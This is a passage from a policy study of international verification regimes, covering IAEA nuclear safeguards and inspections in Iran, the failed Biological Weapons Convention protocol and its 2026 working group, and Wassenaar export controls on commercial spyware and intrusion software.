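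The protocol also allows inspectors to take environmental samples. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium and plutonium. A particle of highly enriched uranium needs to be explained if the plant supposedly makes only reactor fuel, and such particles can persist for years after a clean-up.

States may decline the protocol. In June 2025, nearly three decades after the board approved it, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force but only 144 had protocols, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). For 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states. This is the fullest assurance it gives, and it covered fewer than half of the states the agency inspects. In another 61 states with protocols, the agency was still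 evaluating whether there was any undeclared material or activity. In 31 states without protocols, it could vouch only for what they had declared.

### Surprise visits to the centrifuge hall

Commercial secrecy was hardest to reconcile with inspection at enrichment plants. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. In a centrifuge plant, uranium gas flows through cascades, which are chains of fast-spinning cylinders that each raise the uranium-235 concentration slightly. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator connects them and how often the gas passes through. A medium-sized commercial plant has enough capacity to enrich a significant quantity in about two days, although rearranging the cascades would take longer.

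Inspectors who stayed outside the cascade hall could detect a theft by measuring the declared uranium going in and out. But an operator might also bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it and take it away, and the official accounts would still balance. To guard against this, inspectors wanted to see the equipment in the hall.

The companies had good reasons to keep inspectors out. Urenco, which British, Dutch and German partners founded in the early 1970s, had invested heavily in its centrifuges, and details of the rotors and bearings would have helped both competitors and bomb-makers. Because the IAEA recruits its inspectors from many countries, letting them study the machines could have spread the technology the treaty was meant to contain.

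From 1980 to 1983, governments and inspectors looked for a solution in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The six participants were Australia, Japan, the United States, the three Urenco countries acting together, the IAEA, and Euratom, the European nuclear community. They settled on a limited number of surprise visits, known as limited-frequency unannounced access. At a plant with a capacity of up to 1,000 tonnes of separative work (the industry's measure of enrichment) a year, inspectors could enter the cascade hall 4 to 12 times annually, in addition to their regular inspections outside the hall. The operator had to let them in within two hours of their request.

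Two hours gave staff time to cover exposed parts or put away a dismantled machine, but not to rebuild the piping of a cascade that was making weapons material. Escorts then led the inspectors along an agreed route. The inspectors could look for new pipes, unexpected valves or equipment for drawing off gas at unusual points, but the centrifuge casings hid the rotors.

This compromise was possible because inspectors could find most signs of misuse in the piping and the product, without seeing the valuable secrets inside the machines. It would be harder to repeat where inspectors needed to examine the secret itself, such as a company's software.

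Inspectors have gained better tools since then. They began taking environmental samples at enrichment plants in the 1990s, and at some plants instruments now weigh uranium cylinders and measure enrichment without an inspector present. But several plants have grown far beyond the size assumed in the project, so inspectors have more pipework to check on each visit.

Brazil wanted more secrecy than the Urenco countries had obtained. In 2004 it put up panels to hide the centrifuges at its new plant at Resende, arguing that it had to protect its technology. The IAEA objected that its inspectors could not see enough. After months of talks, they agreed that the centrifuges would stay hidden but inspectors would see more of the pipes and valves around them. Although Brazil is a treaty member and the plant is state-owned, it could still bargain over what inspectors saw. A private company with a supportive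 government might do the same.

### How the duty passes to a private firm

In the United States, Part 75 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations makes the safeguards agreement binding on the companies that the commission licenses to run civilian plants. When the IAEA selects a plant, the company must describe the plant's design and processes, keep accounts that inspectors can audit, and let the inspectors in. It must also report its inventory and transfers of nuclear material on standard forms. These reports go into a government database, which officials use to prepare the American submission to the IAEA.

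A company may ask that especially sensitive information stay on its premises, where inspectors can read it. If the company breaks the rules, it risks fines and possibly the loss of its licence, and wilful violations are crimes. The licence gives the government strong leverage, since no company can run a reactor or a fuel plant without one. The United States has no comparable general licence for running a data centre.

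The American Additional Protocol took effect in 2009. Commerce Department rules apply it to companies without a nuclear licence, such as makers of centrifuge parts. If one of these companies refuses to admit inspectors, the government can seek an administrative warrant, as it can for a chemical plant. The United States reserved the right to exclude places and information from inspection on national security grounds.

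Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, the European Commission has its own nuclear inspectors, who work alongside the IAEA's, and it can punish a company directly, without waiting for the home state to act. In 1990 it placed Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German manufacturer, under outside administration for four months after the firm had shipped uranium to the United States without declaring it. The company challenged the decision at the European Court of Justice and lost.

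Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can do anything like this. The Commission's power depends on an unusually close union of states, and those states also let it fine companies for breaking competition law. European governments could plausibly agree to a similar system for cloud providers' operations in Europe.

### How much inspection there is

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of more than two per location. Chemical inspectors, by comparison, reach only about 4 percent of their industrial sites in a year. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) cites an agency video that puts the 2025 total of verification activities slightly lower, at nearly 3,000. The loss of access in Iran may explain some of the drop. In 2025 the agency also collected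 nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

Coverage is so much denser partly because the agency spends over €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, more than four times the OPCW's budget for verification. The task is also easier in some respects because nuclear plants are few, large and expensive, governments already license them, and their material is radioactive and therefore relatively easy to detect.

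For each state, IAEA analysts estimate how long it would take to obtain weapons material by various routes, such as diverting declared stocks, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. The agency checks more often and more intensively where a route is short or involves the most sensitive material, as it explains in its 2025 report. So far it has applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, and it had already concluded that all nuclear material in each of them was in peaceful use. In almost every case, the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell.

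Companies can also make inspection cheaper. Madden (2026), an IAEA evaluator writing in *Viewpoint*, encourages designers of new reactors to plan for safeguards from the outset, which reduces the burden on the operator and the risk of expensive alterations later. This is a modest request because the nuclear industry already expects inspectors. The owner of an existing data centre, however, would have to pay for such alterations.

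### The Khan network and its suppliers

The Hexapartite project was protecting centrifuge technology that an industry employee had already taken. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 at a Dutch engineering laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He had access to secret centrifuge designs and helped translate some of them. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with design information and suppliers' names, and he soon took charge of an enrichment programme there. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not properly served the summons.

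Pakistan did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty by building its bomb, because it had never joined. But from the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. They bought parts and machinery from companies in several countries and moved much of this equipment through Dubai. One supplier, the Malaysian firm Scomi Precision Engineering, made thousands of centrifuge parts. It said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the Malaysian police accepted this explanation.

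American and British intelligence services uncovered the trade. In October 2003 the authorities diverted a ship, the BBC China, to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Two months later Libya publicly gave up its weapons programmes. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him almost at once, and the government did not let foreign investigators question him.

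Nuclear accounting could not have caught suppliers like Scomi, which made metal parts and had no uranium to count. The Additional Protocol requires states to report the manufacture of some of these parts, but Malaysia had not yet accepted it. Even if it had, a company that did not know what it was making could hardly have declared it correctly. Export controls, customs checks and intelligence were better suited to catching such suppliers. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls and laws that stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It applies even to states that have not joined the treaties on those weapons.

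### Iran since June 2025

Iran's case shows what happens to safeguards when the host government stops cooperating. It offers little evidence of how a private operator treats inspectors, because the state owns Iran's enrichment plants.

For a time the strengthened system worked fairly well in Iran. After an opposition group exposed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, inspectors took environmental samples and found traces of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran said the traces had come in on imported equipment, and the IAEA later matched most of them to Pakistani parts supplied by the Khan network. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and again from January 2016 under its nuclear deal with six world powers. It stopped in February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors could still check the declared uranium, but they no longer had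 the access to other places that the protocol had given them.

On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began its attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June, according to a report by the IAEA (2026). By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran for safety reasons.

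The agency estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities. Iran has not told the agency how much survived or where it is. The detection goal for such material is one month, and nearly 18 months had passed by December 2026.

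In November 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). After a second war began, the agency stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 and resumed it only in early June, with a routine inspection of the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026).

Later that month an interim peace accord between the United States and Iran raised hopes of wider access. Grossi said the accord required inspections, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow them (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). The inspectors did not get into the bombed sites. In October Grossi told the UN Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*).

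Iran replied in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, but that it would resume its safeguards duties once conditions allowed. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also wanted assurances that nobody would disclose or misuse the agency's data, after the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme.

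Nuclear inspectors collect exact locations and building plans, which would also be useful to an attacker. Iran's concern about this information therefore has some basis, although Iran also has an obvious interest in keeping its uranium out of sight. A company that hosts military data would have similar worries about an inspector's notes.

The agency also still does not know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the Associated Press. Iran told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. They cancelled the visit, and Iran's declaration was still incomplete when inspections stopped.

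At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Ten days later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said the agency could not demand access to bombed sites while it refused to condemn the attacks. Rahman (2026), in *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, quotes him as saying that the suspension was a wartime security measure and had nothing to do with secrecy.

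The agency cannot force a state to admit its inspectors. Its board can refer the state to the Security Council, which did much to expose Iraq's programme after Iraq lost a war. The Council's sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections, but did not reopen the sites to inspectors. Grossi told reporters in June that if inspectors do get back in, they will first check whether their seals are intact and whether any material is missing.

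## The Biological Weapons Convention: an inspection system never adopted

The Biological Weapons Convention, like the chemical convention, bans a whole class of weapon, but it has no inspectors. It took effect in 1975 and now has 190 members, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Between 1995 and 2001 its members negotiated a supplementary protocol that would have sent international teams to vaccine plants and private laboratories. The chemical industry had helped write its own inspection rules, but the American drug industry opposed much of the draft protocol. The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001.

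### A ban that nobody checks

Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins whose type or quantity has no peaceful justification. The ban also covers equipment for using them as weapons. As with chemicals, legality depends on purpose, so a company may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

The 1972 convention does not require members to declare their facilities and creates no body to check them. Since 1987 members have exchanged annual reports on matters such as high-containment laboratories, but nobody verifies the reports and many governments do not send them. A government that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made such a complaint in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected it. The convention's permanent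 staff is a support unit of four people in Geneva.

The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then broke it on an enormous scale. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and other medicines. Biopreparat did some real pharmaceutical work, but its institutes and plants also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, an enterprise that made pesticides served as cover for an anthrax factory. Western governments suspected violations, especially after anthrax from a military plant killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, and no inspector had the right to investigate. The West learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

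Biopreparat belonged to the state, so it is not evidence that private drug companies cheat. But it showed that a nominally civilian facility could be part of a weapons program, so the protocol's designers wanted some access to commercial sites too.

### What the draft required of companies

From 1995, negotiators met in Geneva several times a year as the Ad Hoc Group. Progress was slow. A draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) has square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed, around the deadline for the first declarations and even around the word "verification". In late March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a compromise text intended to settle the oldest disputes (Brugger, *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*). The text was 210 pages long.

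Under Tóth's text, a company's duties would have started with a declaration made through its government. Each state would have reported every year on its biodefence, meaning its work to protect soldiers and civilians from germ weapons. It would also have listed the sites most useful to a weapons programme, such as laboratories with the highest level of containment, vaccine plants, and places that did certain kinds of work with listed germs and toxins, so a company that only pressed tablets would have had nothing to declare.

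An international secretariat would then have picked declared sites at random for what the draft called transparency visits. Up to four visitors would have come for two days, after two weeks' notice. The host would have decided how much they saw, and they would have had no right to take samples. If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, the secretariat or another government could have asked questions and then proposed a clarification visit, which the host could have declined. The draft capped all visits at 120 a year worldwide, fewer than chemical weapons inspectors make to industrial sites.

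Investigations were the draft's version of challenge inspections. A state that suspected a particular plant would have submitted its evidence to an executive council, and an investigation could have gone ahead only if a majority voted in favour. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless there is a vote to stop it. Once inside the plant, the draft's investigators could have interviewed staff, read records and, within the limits of managed access, taken samples.

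### The drug companies' case

The industry's trade body, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), supported the ban and accepted that some kind of compliance agreement was desirable, but it objected to visits that were not prompted by an accusation.

The companies' first worry was that an inspector could carry away trade secrets in a tiny sample. A drug firm may spend years breeding or engineering a microbe that produces a medicine in quantity, but anyone who obtains a few living cells can grow more, much as software can be copied. A swab from a fermenter, the tank where the microbes grow, might therefore contain the firm's most valuable asset. An expert may also be able to work out from the size and order of the fermenters, filters and purification columns how a competitor makes its product, or that it is about to make a new one. Patents offer limited protection,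 because firms keep many production methods secret and have often not yet filed patents on early research.

The companies also feared for their reputations. Bad publicity about one plant threatens a vaccine maker more than a chemical company, because a vaccine maker depends on the trust of doctors, parents and regulators. A report that inspectors suspected it of making germ weapons could ruin it even if they later found nothing. American firms had some reason for this fear. In 1994 a Russian team visited Pfizer sites in the United States, in return for Western visits to Biopreparat. An inspector looking for grounds for suspicion could have cited the history of one of those sites, the Vigo plant in Indiana, which the US Army had built during the Second World War to produce germ weapons and Pfizer had later converted to make antibiotics.

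Brown (2021), a treaty official at the US Commerce Department, quotes a joint statement by the presidents of PhRMA and its biotechnology counterpart. They called clarification visits "low-threshold challenge inspections" that would do little for the convention while putting research and business operations at risk. Seachrist, reporting for the trade publication BioWorld, writes that the industry instead wanted extensive declarations, and inspections only after a government had presented its case against another. Industry leaders argued that random visits were unlikely to catch anyone breaking the treaty.

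By 2001, Tóth's text had addressed some of these objections. Visitors on a transparency visit could not demand samples, so the risk of a stolen strain arose mainly in investigations, which the industry said it could accept. The worries about equipment and reputation applied to both visits and investigations.

### Trial visits and the argument for managed access

In the 1990s several governments, including Britain, Australia, Brazil, and Canada jointly with the Netherlands, held practice visits at vaccine plants and other biological sites. Their reports to the negotiators were mostly encouraging. Visitors with the right training could judge whether a site's work matched its declaration by touring the site, questioning staff and reading production records. Hosts could usually protect their secrets by covering equipment, removing names from documents or finding another way to answer a question.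 Sampling was the most sensitive part, but the trials suggested that it was often unnecessary on a routine visit.

These findings are better evidence about secrecy than about detection. The hosts had volunteered and had no weapons to hide, so the visits did not test whether inspectors could detect deliberate concealment.

Supporters of the protocol thought that managed access answered the industry's main objection. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group that campaigns on arms and science policy, discussed the question with PhRMA, and they agreed on a fair amount. Their paper, available from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2016), suggests borrowing the chemical convention's access rules, adapted for the differences between chemicals and living material.

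Some people inside the industry went further than their trade associations. CSIS, a Washington think tank, invited more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections in detail (CSIS 2004). They built on the work of earlier groups of industry experts, who had disputed the prevailing view that nobody could monitor the convention effectively without compromising trade or defence secrets. By then, however, there was no longer a draft treaty to apply the plans to.

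Drug plants are also used to inspectors. Officials from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read batch records, take samples and walk through production areas. Supporters of the protocol often cited these inspections, but they differ from treaty visits in two ways. American law punishes FDA officials for leaking trade secrets, while a treaty inspector might go home to a country with a rival industry. A company must also admit the FDA if it wants to sell its drug, an incentive the treaty visits lacked.

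### Why Washington said no

Ambassador Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced the rejection in Geneva on 25 July 2001. He said the draft would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk", according to the text of his speech published by the Washington File, a US government news service (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Trade secrets were thus one objection among several. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) also lists commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls among the disputes that made the talks fail.

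The doubt about detection was serious. A fermenter can make vaccine one month and a weapon the next, and a government with a secret programme would be unlikely to declare the site. UN inspectors in Iraq had much stronger powers than the protocol would have granted. They visited Al Hakam from 1991, which Iraq presented as an animal-feed plant, but Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had made anthrax there. Suppliers' records exposed the programme by showing that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, than its hospitals could have used. Mahley's critics could cite the same case, since the inspectors did eventually uncover the programme by checking Iraq's account against other evidence. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, made a more modest argument to Congress that July. He conceded that the protocol had clear imperfections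 but said that completing it would improve American security, as the Washington File (2001) reports.

The US government may have cared more about protecting its biodefence work than about protecting drug companies' secrets. In September 2001 American journalists revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada with equipment bought on the open market, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials insisted that both projects were defensive. Declaring such work would have shown adversaries where American defences were weak and raised questions about whether the projects were legal.

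Export controls divided the negotiators along different lines. The United States and its allies coordinate their licensing of biological equipment through an informal club, the Australia Group. Iran, China, Pakistan and others saw this as discrimination against developing countries and wanted the protocol to restrain it. Washington wanted to keep its controls unchanged, and *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) lists the threat to them among the American reasons for seeking alternatives. Some American arms-control specialists believe that this dispute would have stopped the talks anyway, because a few governments were withholding their agreement until their demands were met. The group worked by consensus, so they could have done this indefinitely.

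A further concession on trade secrets would probably not have rescued the draft. The United States rejected any legally binding protocol, not just Tóth's text, as the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, noted at the time. But years of concessions to companies and military laboratories had left the proposed visits short, rare and largely under the host's control, and opponents then used that weakness to argue against having visits at all. The talks collapsed that summer. In December the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the convention's members mostly avoided the subject of verification for the next two decades.

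### The working group at the end of 2026

The members reopened the question in December 2022 by creating a working group on strengthening the convention. The group has covered seven topics, and its original schedule gave compliance and verification 10 of 60 meeting days, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. It too decides by consensus. It was supposed to finish in December 2025 but failed to agree on a report, and the members added another session in February 2026.

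The BWC Working Group is not close to adopting inspections. The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes a second working group on compliance and verification, which would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, ways to investigate allegations quickly, and possibly a new international organisation. The second group would have to protect intellectual property and "confidential proprietary rights". It would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless the members called a special conference sooner. The draft also encourages governments to try out verification measures "in close cooperation with the relevant industries" and report what they learn, much as some did in the 1990s.

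CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that, during the August 2026 session, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" and India wanted any verification to apply equally to all members. On the last day, the Dutch delegate found a compromise on what the new group should discuss, using the convention's own wording about prohibited activities, agents and equipment. By then states had agreed on 93.5 percent of the report's text, formally or informally, though any of them could still reopen it. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists transfer controls among the most contested remaining points. The same issue had divided the Ad Hoc Group a quarter of a century earlier.

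American policy on verification is unclear. In September 2025, President Trump promised the UN General Assembly that his administration would enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system" (quoted in The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*). The flyer *Modern Tools for Modern Threats (2025)* lists an American under secretary of state as the keynote speaker at a Geneva event that December on using AI to verify the convention. Trump did not say what data the system would analyse. Software could compare trade records, publications and satellite images without anyone entering a plant, but if it needed a company's production records, the company would have the same objections as in 2001.

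The final session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report and verification still under discussion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. In August Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that he remained optimistic but warned that the whole process risked "imploding" if they failed to agree. Some delegates were already wondering privately whether another forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggested the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no clause on sharing technology for delegates to dispute.

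## The Wassenaar Arrangement: export controls on hacking software

Export controls can reach suppliers that nuclear inspectors miss. The 42 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, and since 2013 they have also used them against companies that sell hacking software. The arrangement has no inspectors and no legal force, but its members have more than a decade of experience treating a digital product somewhat like a weapon.

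### One list, 42 licensing offices

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, a Cold War committee through which 17 Western-aligned countries kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Any COCOM member could veto another's sale. The new group, which started work in 1996 and included Russia, dropped the veto. Under the arrangement, each state is solely responsible for its own export decisions.

The members share two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies, and every member must agree to an addition. Each government writes the lists into its own law and requires its companies to get a licence before exporting anything on them. To apply, a company describes the product, the buyer, the final user and the intended use. Officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The World Trade Organization describes the arrangement's decisions as "politically binding",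 so governments have promised to follow them but are not legally required to.

Every six months, members report their sales of arms and some dual-use goods to countries outside the group, along with certain sales they refused. One member may approve a sale that another has refused. If the goods are sensitive and the refusal came within the past three years, the approving member must notify the others within 60 days. But no member can compel another to comply, according to *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, a study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

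### What counts as intrusion software

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists reported that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that used them against dissidents. France and Britain pressed for controls, and in December 2013 the Arrangement's members extended its control list to systems that monitor internet traffic and to tools for making and running "intrusion software".

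The definition has two requirements, according to Bromley and Maletta's SIPRI study *Export Controls and Spyware* (2025). A program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat a device's other protections. It must also extract or alter data, or change how another program runs so that that program carries out instructions from outside.

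The controls cover systems that generate intrusion software, deliver it or control it once it reaches a target, as well as the know-how for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. With a typical spyware product, a police officer uses a console to infect a suspect's phone and collect the messages on it. The console needs an export licence, but the program on the phone does not. If the program needed one too, the suspect might break the law by taking the phone abroad.

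Security researchers soon noticed that the definition also covered their work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get past a program's defences. Explaining the exploit to a manufacturer in another country could count as exporting the know-how for intrusion software.

### The American draft and the amendments

The European Union applied the new controls from the end of 2014. In May 2015, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that was stricter than the list required. Companies would have needed a licence to export to any country except Canada. The department also planned to refuse most applications for products that could exploit zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

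The department received nearly 300 comments, most of them critical. A company with engineers in several countries might have needed licences for its own staff to discuss a bug. A researcher might have had to wait for permission to report a flaw while criminals were exploiting it. Even human rights groups that wanted to restrain spyware joined technology companies in asking for changes. The Stimson Center blames part of the trouble on too little consultation with security researchers, and possibly on poor coordination between the officials who negotiated the controls and those who had to apply them. The chemical industry, by contrast, held trial inspections years before its treaty took effect.

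The Commerce Department dropped the draft, and the United States asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted know-how exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the controls on equipment, which had covered systems for "communication with" intrusion software, by replacing that phrase, which could describe many defensive products, with "command and control."

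The final American rule came out in October 2021 and took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members agreed on the controls. An exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports exempts most sales from licensing. The rule still requires licenses mainly for sales to governments and other customers in countries that the US government distrusts.

### The same tool for a bank and a security service

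Suppose an American company sells a product for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a network to find its weaknesses. The product builds a program that evades antivirus software, takes over a computer and reports to a server that the tester controls. A bank buys it to test whether its staff would notice an intruder. A security service in the same country buys the same product and uses it on a journalist's laptop.

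The 2013 controls could cover both sales, and the 2017 notes did not explicitly exclude testing tools. *Principles for State Approaches to Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (2024) distinguishes "permissioned" from "unpermissioned" intrusion. Unlike the journalist, the bank has given permission for the attack, but a control list describes a product's technical features, not whether the target's owner has agreed to its use.

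Under the American rule, the need for a licence therefore depends on the customer. Even in many countries that Washington restricts on security grounds, a seller can supply the tool to a bank without a licence because the rule treats financial firms as favoured customers, but supplying it to the security service would require one. The exception also does not apply if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

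This is a reasonable solution, but it depends on what the seller knows, and the bank could pass a copy to the security service. Chemical inspectors can ask why a plant has more of a substance than it needs, but one copy of a program is enough for either use. Criminals have used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing product, for years. Other testing tools are free to download, and the Wassenaar lists exempt software in the public domain.

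Full spyware systems are easier to classify. Bromley and Maletta think "single-use" describes them better than "dual-use", since companies design them only for police and intelligence agencies. The dispute over testing tools was therefore mostly about products that the controls' sponsors had not meant to restrict.

### What happened to the spyware companies

EU governments reported between 7 and 25 licences or applications a year for intrusion-software systems from 2015 to 2022. These figures are a poor measure of spyware exports, because some governments appear to use the same category for advanced testing tools and exploits. Only 14 of the 27 member states supplied data on surveillance exports for 2022. The figures also exclude sales that companies abandoned because they expected a refusal.

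Individual companies provide better evidence. Hacking Team, a spyware maker in Milan, lost its general export licence in 2016, after leaked emails had exposed its dealings with governments such as Sudan's. Italy then required a separate application for each sale outside the EU. Hacking Team's business declined and the company was sold, but its successor, Memento Labs, was still selling spyware in 2025. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher with supplying spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. They alleged that the managers had used a Bulgarian company to disguise the deal. FinFisher had already gone out of business.

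*Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) describes Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. Its founder, the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, ran a surveillance business in Cyprus until the police investigated it in 2019, and then built up operations in Greece. The move followed a police investigation rather than a refused licence, so it does not prove that export controls drive companies abroad. Greece, unlike Cyprus, belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, yet its government later acknowledged that it had licensed Predator for export to Madagascar.

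The United States has also acted against vendors directly. In November 2021 it put two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, on a trade blacklist, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to them. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Dilian and on companies in the Intellexa group. Unlike the chemical convention's sanctions, these measures applied to the companies themselves and required no other country's agreement.

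The blacklisting hurt NSO, which struggled with its debts. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris abandoned talks to buy its technology after the White House objected. But NSO stayed in business, and American investors bought control of it in 2025. The American government can also relax such measures as easily as it imposes them. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people it had linked to Intellexa.

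The rest of the market is harder to track. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 entities in 42 countries, including investors and individuals as well as vendors. If a government refuses a licence to one company in such a network, another company in the network may apply instead.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France began a separate effort, the Pall Mall Process, in February 2024. It deals with "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities" and includes companies and campaign groups as well as governments. The process launched a voluntary code for states at a meeting in Paris in April 2025, according to the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025). The code's supporters promise, among other things, to use export controls to reduce the risk that these capabilities will be used irresponsibly.

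The code does not define the products it covers. Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, report that British and French officials have in mind spyware, hacking for hire, and software flaws with the exploits that use them. This vagueness avoids a repeat of the 2015 quarrel, but it also lets each government decide what it has promised to control. The guide, which the British Foreign Office helped to fund, lists 27 states that have endorsed the code. Those states are home to only 15 of the 43 spyware makers that Bromley and Maletta counted in 2025. Israel has 11 of the companies and India has five, and neither country is on the list.

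The first guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. They ask businesses that develop, sell or finance the tools to vet customers, build in technical safeguards, and monitor and report abuse. They also ask companies to stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, and to "consider" remedies for victims. Fourteen governments, including the United States, endorsed the guidelines at a conference attended by 43 countries (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*).

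No industry body endorsed the Pall Mall Process commitments, and ignoring them carries no penalty. Large technology and security companies attended the 2024 launch, but the companies whose products had been linked to abuse did not. Any pressure on those companies will have to come from governments that buy their tools or license their export. In 2025, some participants complained that Britain and France wanted to restrict other states' access to spyware while promoting their own spyware industries. Developing countries had made a similar complaint about the Australia Group's controls on biological equipment.

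Civil society groups had asked for stricter terms, including mandatory kill switches and more transparency, according to Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights group (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center told Starks that countries are taking steps at home but that there is no clear way to track them. Without a common report to compare, other governments can hardly tell which states are keeping their promises.

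### Licensing code across borders

Some states outside the arrangement also apply its control lists. Of the 43 spyware makers, 18 are in non-member states, but 16 of those are in Israel, Cyprus, North Macedonia, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, which all apply the Wassenaar list or the EU list that incorporates it. Only two known companies, both Chinese, are in a country that applies neither list. The true number is probably higher, because Bromley and Maletta had fewer sources on China and Russia than on Europe and North America.

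How governments use the list matters more. Wassenaar guidelines recommend weighing human rights when a state exports conventional weapons, but make no such recommendation for dual-use goods. EU rules go further by directing governments to consider the risk of repression when the buyer is a foreign army or security force. A licensing office can also do a lot on its own. In 2021, after reports of abuses involving NSO's Pegasus spyware, Israel cut the number of countries eligible to buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37, according to the Israeli press.

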